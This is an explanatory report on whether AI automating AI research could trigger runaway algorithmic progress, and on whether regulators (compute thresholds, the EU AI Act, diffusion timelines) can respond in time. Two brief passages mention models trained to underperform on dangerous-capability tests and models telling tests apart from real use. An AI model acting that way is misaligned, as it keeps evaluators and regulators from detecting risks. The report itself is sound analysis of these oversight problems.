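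They add that the past may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected budgets to keep growing. AI systems doing research on a fixed budget would look for methods that suit it, much as university groups do now. Ho thinks new algorithms that bring large gains at a fixed budget are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Better training data might get around the limit, but he does not know how far. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a single year.

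### Work that is hard to divide

Doubling all the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). A factory that doubles all its inputs, by contrast, can at least make twice as many of the same goods.

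The standard model can allow for some duplication, for example by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 41%. But the gain is then the same for every further doubling, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises Trammell's argument that there may be a cap, because even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well a developer can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Historical data can't rule this out, because no company has employed that many researchers.

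A developer could partly avoid the problem by making its AI researchers faster or more capable instead of more numerous. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues, as ten researchers would. The time experiments take to run would then be more of a constraint.

### How much faster research labour must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to the effect on individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Her calculation has three steps:

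1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
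3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Holding the new pace for several months takes still more labour, and she suggests that the speed-up may now be about 10 times.

Cotra uses "a 10-fold speed-up" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less.

How much faster algorithms must improve to double the overall rate of progress depends on how much of the earlier progress came from them. If they supplied half, they must improve 3 times as fast, but if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. The size of the overall speed-up matters more. If algorithms supplied half, a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times as much labour. A speed-up of 3 times, the high end, requires algorithms to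 improve 5 times as fast, which takes 25 times as much labour.

The second step is just as sensitive to the formula.

| How labour and compute combine | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | If 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 8 times | 27 times |
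| Equal weights, ρ = −0.5 | 5.8 times | 42 times |

All these figures assume that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If Anthropic had twice as much of this compute as it would have had on the old trend, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2 and 4.5.

The standard model can also be used to test the third step. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and r is 1. After six months at twice the old pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and keeping up that pace takes 3 times as much labour as at the start, so Cotra's figure of 4 becomes 12. At three times the old pace, her figure of 9 becomes 81. If r is 2, the results are about 7 and 27 instead of 12 and 81. Her 10-fold estimate fits a modest or recent acceleration of algorithms better than a threefold acceleration that has lasted for months.

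Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement adds little, because METR considers those polls very weak evidence and the calculation allows anything from about 2 to 80. Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research, which even a reliable figure for the present speed-up would not show.

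### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate this in September 2026. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which they take to be ln 3 / ln 3 = 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5

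The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimated it by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit, and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview as a generous figure for the newer one. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was probably strengthening.

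The conclusion is less secure than the gap between the estimated gain (9%) and the threshold (15%) suggests. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain. Other errors would make the loop weaker. The fourfold figure is self-reported and refers to labour. Under Cotra's formula, it would raise total research effort only twofold, or about 4% per point. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

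An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the gain per point to rise as models take over more of the work, but they describe how a spurt could end. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run and AI improves only one of them, the whole run can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process eventually needs no compute.

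### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The standard model treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible because no number of first-year students could replace a leading scientist. His October 2026 paper therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on the tasks it can do.

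An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone leaves a fixed number of chips to cover more and more tasks. The returns for efficiency and capability must each be above 1.

Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, both in logarithmic units per year, and gets 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After adjusting for how well tasks can substitute for one another, he gets a return of 3.45.

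He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of combinations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

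His efficiency rate is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running open models, which would put the return at 1.36 if used alone. One-sixth goes to the part of the LSTM study's gains that does not depend on scale, which would put the return at 0.1 if used alone. Counting compute for experiments as a research input would lower his central figure from 1.07 to 0.8.

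The capability figure is also based on little data, since only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people longer than four hours. Fitting the lengths of all tasks over one hour would have given a return of about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, where OpenAI's agents have been much less reliable. Because the model leaves out limits on experiments, progress could stall even if both returns were above 1.

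### What would settle the disagreements

AI companies already have data on some of these points of disagreement. Their records would show how much training compute their models have used since 2024, how fast efficiency has improved, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Access to this data would narrow the estimates of r and could change Cunningham and his co-authors' conclusion in either direction.

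Better records would do less to settle disagreements about the model. Staff, experiments and training runs have grown together, so past data can't easily show what would happen if AI labour grew alone. A company could find out by randomly giving some teams more labour, some more compute and some both. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest using AI labour instead of people in such an experiment to keep the cost down.

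The increases in labour would have to be large. Doubling labour raises effort about 1.4-fold at all three values of ρ in the earlier table, so an experiment with a small increase could not distinguish between them. With 100 times the labour, the predicted increase in effort ranges from 3.3-fold to 10-fold. Companies could run that many AI agents for a trial, though few could hire that many people.

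The teams given more labour and more compute would test Trammell's argument. If 100 times as much of each produced only a few times as much progress, that would show the work is hard to divide. Another group could have plenty of labour and compute for experiments but a fixed limit on the size of any training run. If it stopped finding improvements while other teams kept finding more, that would show training-run size is a bottleneck.

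## Whether institutions can respond in time

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone knows whether its progress will keep accelerating. Lawmakers struggled to keep up with new technologies long before AI, and today's dispute draws on two ideas from that experience.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

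Collingridge recommended moving in small steps and choosing flexible designs, so that people could notice mistakes early and correct them easily. He did not conclude that governments should block anything that might turn out badly.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law adapts to it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set it out in a 2011 book he edited with two colleagues. He argued that many laws assume technology will stay as it was when legislators wrote them, and that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower at updating the law while technology was changing faster.

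The two ideas describe problems that need different remedies, and governments face both problems with AI. A government gains little by legislating faster if it doesn't know what harm to expect, and more research won't help if it knows the harm but its procedures are too slow.

### How a compute threshold loses its meaning

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that developers can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it, and only rich companies can afford much of it.

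The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can also try to show that the model poses no such risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in their laws on leading models. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked.

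As methods improve, a fixed number of operations produces more capable models. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years. The table applies this to four of the rates discussed earlier. The last column takes a model that needed exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when EU lawmakers agreed on the Act, and shows how much compute would be needed to match it by August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

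| Fall in compute per year | Basis of the rate | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Training contest with fixed data | 4.9 years | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 times | Studies of pre-training, rounded | 2.1 years | 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | Anson Ho's best guess | 1 year | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | Scher's estimate for catching up | 7 months | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

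The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that a training run as small as those in Tencent's tests of transformer modifications could now match a leading model of 2023. But even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, the threshold would have been nearly 20 times too high to catch models as capable as those of 2023 by the time the Commission could enforce it.

Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute already place some models unexpectedly below regulatory thresholds. Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's threshold, although it scores about as high as Grok 4, and GPT-5 falls below the American one. Their actual training compute could be higher.

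The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may also cover more models than regulators can examine. Developers' budgets have grown since 2023, and in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A single outdated threshold can therefore cover many unremarkable models while missing a capable one whose developer used compute efficiently.

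Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ansari found that neither the EU threshold nor the American order attached any obligation to this later use. He suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

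### Lowering, supplementing or replacing the threshold

One response is to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, Barnett (2026) considers how this would work under an international agreement to halt AI development, which would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move most AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller groups of chips. He thinks this would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

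One H100, a data-centre processor, can do about 10²² FLOP of useful training in a year. For it to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in that time, the compute needed would have to fall 10,000-fold. By a rough calculation, that would take about 20 years if the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year, 8 years at 3-fold, 4 years at 10-fold and just over 2 years at 60-fold.

The shorter times probably underestimate how long someone training from scratch would need. Much of the measured progress seems to appear only when training uses a lot of compute, as the LSTM experiments suggest, so a person with one processor would not benefit from it. But that person could instead start from an open model or train on another model's answers, which takes far less compute.

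Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict AI research for a halt to last more than a few months, and he accepts that other countries would find this hard to verify. He recommends acting early because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. His proposals include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

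His plan needs a much more reliable threshold than the EU does, because a ban fails if it misses even one dangerous run. The EU uses its threshold only to choose which models officials examine, so it can miss a few and still be useful.

Even for that more modest purpose, lowering the threshold has a drawback. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that better algorithms create reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Regulators would have to lower it to keep covering the same abilities. But as those abilities become cheaper, a lower threshold would also cover start-ups and university groups, leaving officials with more developers to supervise. They add that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may learn to cope with a given ability. They advise against writing effective compute into law,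 since regulators would first have to agree on a measure of performance and could apply it only after training.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold as budgets grow so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than tracking a fixed level of ability. This would keep the number of models to examine manageable. The drawback is that cheaper models with a dangerous ability would fall below the threshold and go unexamined, just as more people gained access to that ability.

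Regulators can also use criteria other than compute. The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on factors such as the size and quality of its training data and its number of business users. A Joint Research Centre study proposes using the number of people who use a model as an indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Better algorithms would not make this measure less useful, but officials would learn the number only after release. Tests of dangerous abilities more directly measure what regulators care about, but they take more work, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

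The last response is to regulate companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any threshold set around today's leading models will eventually cover small firms that cannot afford to comply. Large AI companies are easier to identify than their products and change more slowly. California combines the two approaches, and its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. Regulating large companies works well while they pose the greatest dangers, but it does little about small groups that modify open models, and algorithmic progress lets such groups do more.

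### A language-model technique in biology

A threshold can also fail because researchers apply a technique in a field that lawmakers hadn't considered. The Evo model learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. In September 2025, its developers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory.

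These viruses don't infect people, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the original training data. The experiment still showed that a training objective from language processing could help design a working virus.

The EU's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and Evo 2, the larger successor to the first Evo model, would have fallen below it anyway. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

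American officials had anticipated the problem. Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that one model had probably crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement.

A lower compute threshold may not suit biology anyway. Specialised biological tools take roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Controls on ordering DNA or on laboratory work might be more useful, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it.

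### Seven years of EU legislation

The AI Act gives a rough measure of how long a large institution takes to respond. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the current dates for most of the later steps.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
| Lawmakers agree on the text | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
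| First prohibitions apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can fine developers of these models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

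The 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models because it came 19 months before ChatGPT. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and the EU could enforce them three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Over that period, the compute needed for a given result would have fallen about 6-fold at a rate of 1.6 times a year, and nearly 5,000-fold at 10 times a year.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their national authorities, delays that had little to do with new inventions. The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Five days before these powers took effect, the unit responsible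 for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to her earlier article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The compute threshold is a better test of the pacing problem, because legislators expected it to go out of date. They told the Commission to update it as technology develops and allowed it to do so without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a report about an internal note, listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April the Commission had still not promised a change, and in September Ansari listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force. A quick procedure doesn't help much if officials can't agree on a replacement.

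The EU has also shown it can act within months. The same Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*).

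Apps of this kind had existed since at least 2019, and the final step took less than five months, so most of the delay came before politicians decided to act.

Officials can also follow developments faster than they can legislate. In November 2026, the EU's AI Office presented an assessment of recent technology that included the automation of AI research, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat notes, so the lack of federal rules in the United States is largely a choice.

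### How long defenders have

Laws are only one way to respond to a dangerous ability. Companies can repair vulnerable software, hospitals can prepare for outbreaks and banks can change how they check identities. They need to finish before the ability becomes widely available, so they have only the time between its first appearance and its spread.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

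performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Both improve over time as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. As they improve, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget yields more performance (the performance effect). A large company therefore tends to reach new abilities first, even as others catch up with its old ones.

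In their example, the cost of training a network to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The price of computation halved about every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 50 is equivalent to a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, close to the estimates for vision algorithms described earlier.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long defenders have. Suppose a follower can spend a hundredth as much as the leader and hardware prices keep falling at that rate. The follower would match the leader's present model in about 5.6 years if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, 3.2 years at 3-fold, 1.7 years at 10-fold and one year at 60-fold.

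In practice the wait is often shorter, because some companies with large budgets release their models' weights. Barnett notes that a leading model might need 10,000 or more processors to train but only a few to run, and its weights take up about a terabyte, so nobody could be sure of recalling every copy.

Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before an ability spreads to build defences with the leading models. A company could, for example, search for flaws in widely used software and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. But in biology, an attack may remain easier than a defence even with the better model. They also want leading companies to tell governments about dangerous abilities early, which would give defenders more time without slowing anyone's research.

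In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Its later estimates, made with a different method, were three months and then four in 2026. The lag probably fell between 2024 and 2025, but there is no sign it has fallen since. Even a constant lag would become harder to manage if models improved faster, because defenders would face a larger jump in ability every four months.

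### The case that progress is outrunning oversight

Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors argued in the journal *Science* in 2024 that governments were badly unprepared for how fast AI might improve. They proposed rules that would take effect automatically when models reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so lawmakers would not have to guess the pace correctly. Governments could agree on a response in advance instead of starting to negotiate once a danger appeared.

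The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious and recommends no particular policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology keeps changing while the evidence comes in, so a study of last year's models may be of little use for judging this year's.

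People inside the industry have made similar arguments. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' abilities and risks but had only weak obligations to tell governments. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to ETV Bharat. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, an idea Sam Altman of OpenAI supported.

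Amodei's warning is somewhat more credible because a slowdown could cost his company money. But he made it while Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's estimate. METR also found no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the company's progress within the next 12 months. Calling for everyone to slow down is easier than deciding to slow down alone, and it does not commit any company to a particular speed.

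### The case that slow adoption leaves enough time

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to rely on those products. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations have to retrain staff, change how they work and satisfy regulators before they can rely on the resulting products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, governments should watch how people use AI and adapt as they did with earlier technologies.

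The adoption figures partly support both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer. In some countries over half the population uses it, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. People can also use AI without depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

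Slow adoption is more reassuring about jobs or hospitals than about misuse, because a criminal breaking into a computer network doesn't need a regulator's approval or a company-wide training programme. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools and that some of the best protection lies outside the model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

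AI companies are a more difficult exception because their researchers already rely heavily on AI agents. If progress speeds up first in AI research, slow adoption in the rest of the economy won't restrain it.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they published an article with several forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that a system able to do essentially all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They mainly disagree about how likely that is, so evidence that AI can improve itself with little human help would weaken the case for ordinary adaptation.

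### Whether early rules do more harm than late ones

Some critics accept that AI may move quickly but think hasty laws would make matters worse. Sara Hooker, who named the hardware lottery, has called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The EU's threshold is some evidence for her view, since it looked outdated before the Commission could enforce it. Rules also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and rules that restrict access to powerful models could leave a few companies in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor share this last concern and would rather make society more resilient than limit access to the technology.

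Early rules haven't always become entrenched, however. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before most of them took effect. Both cases suggest that a government can undo a bad rule fairly quickly if it wants to, whereas a developer can't recall a dangerous model's weights after releasing them. Companies may still have spent money complying with a rule before it is undone.

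This makes the type of rule more important than its timing. A duty to report training runs and test results costs little, can be repealed, and produces some of the evidence that policymakers lack. A ban on certain research would do far more harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Barnett says his immediate proposals would impose relatively small costs and would not halt development. But he also suggests compulsory location tracking in every new AI chip, which would give governments considerable power and might be hard to repeal.

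Rules that take effect at an agreed level of ability would avoid some of these costs, because nobody has to comply until a model reaches that level. Such rules depend on tests that detect the ability in time. Bengio and colleagues report that these tests have become harder to run reliably, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer or regulator could therefore miss a dangerous ability until after the model's release, when defenders may already have lost some of their roughly four months.
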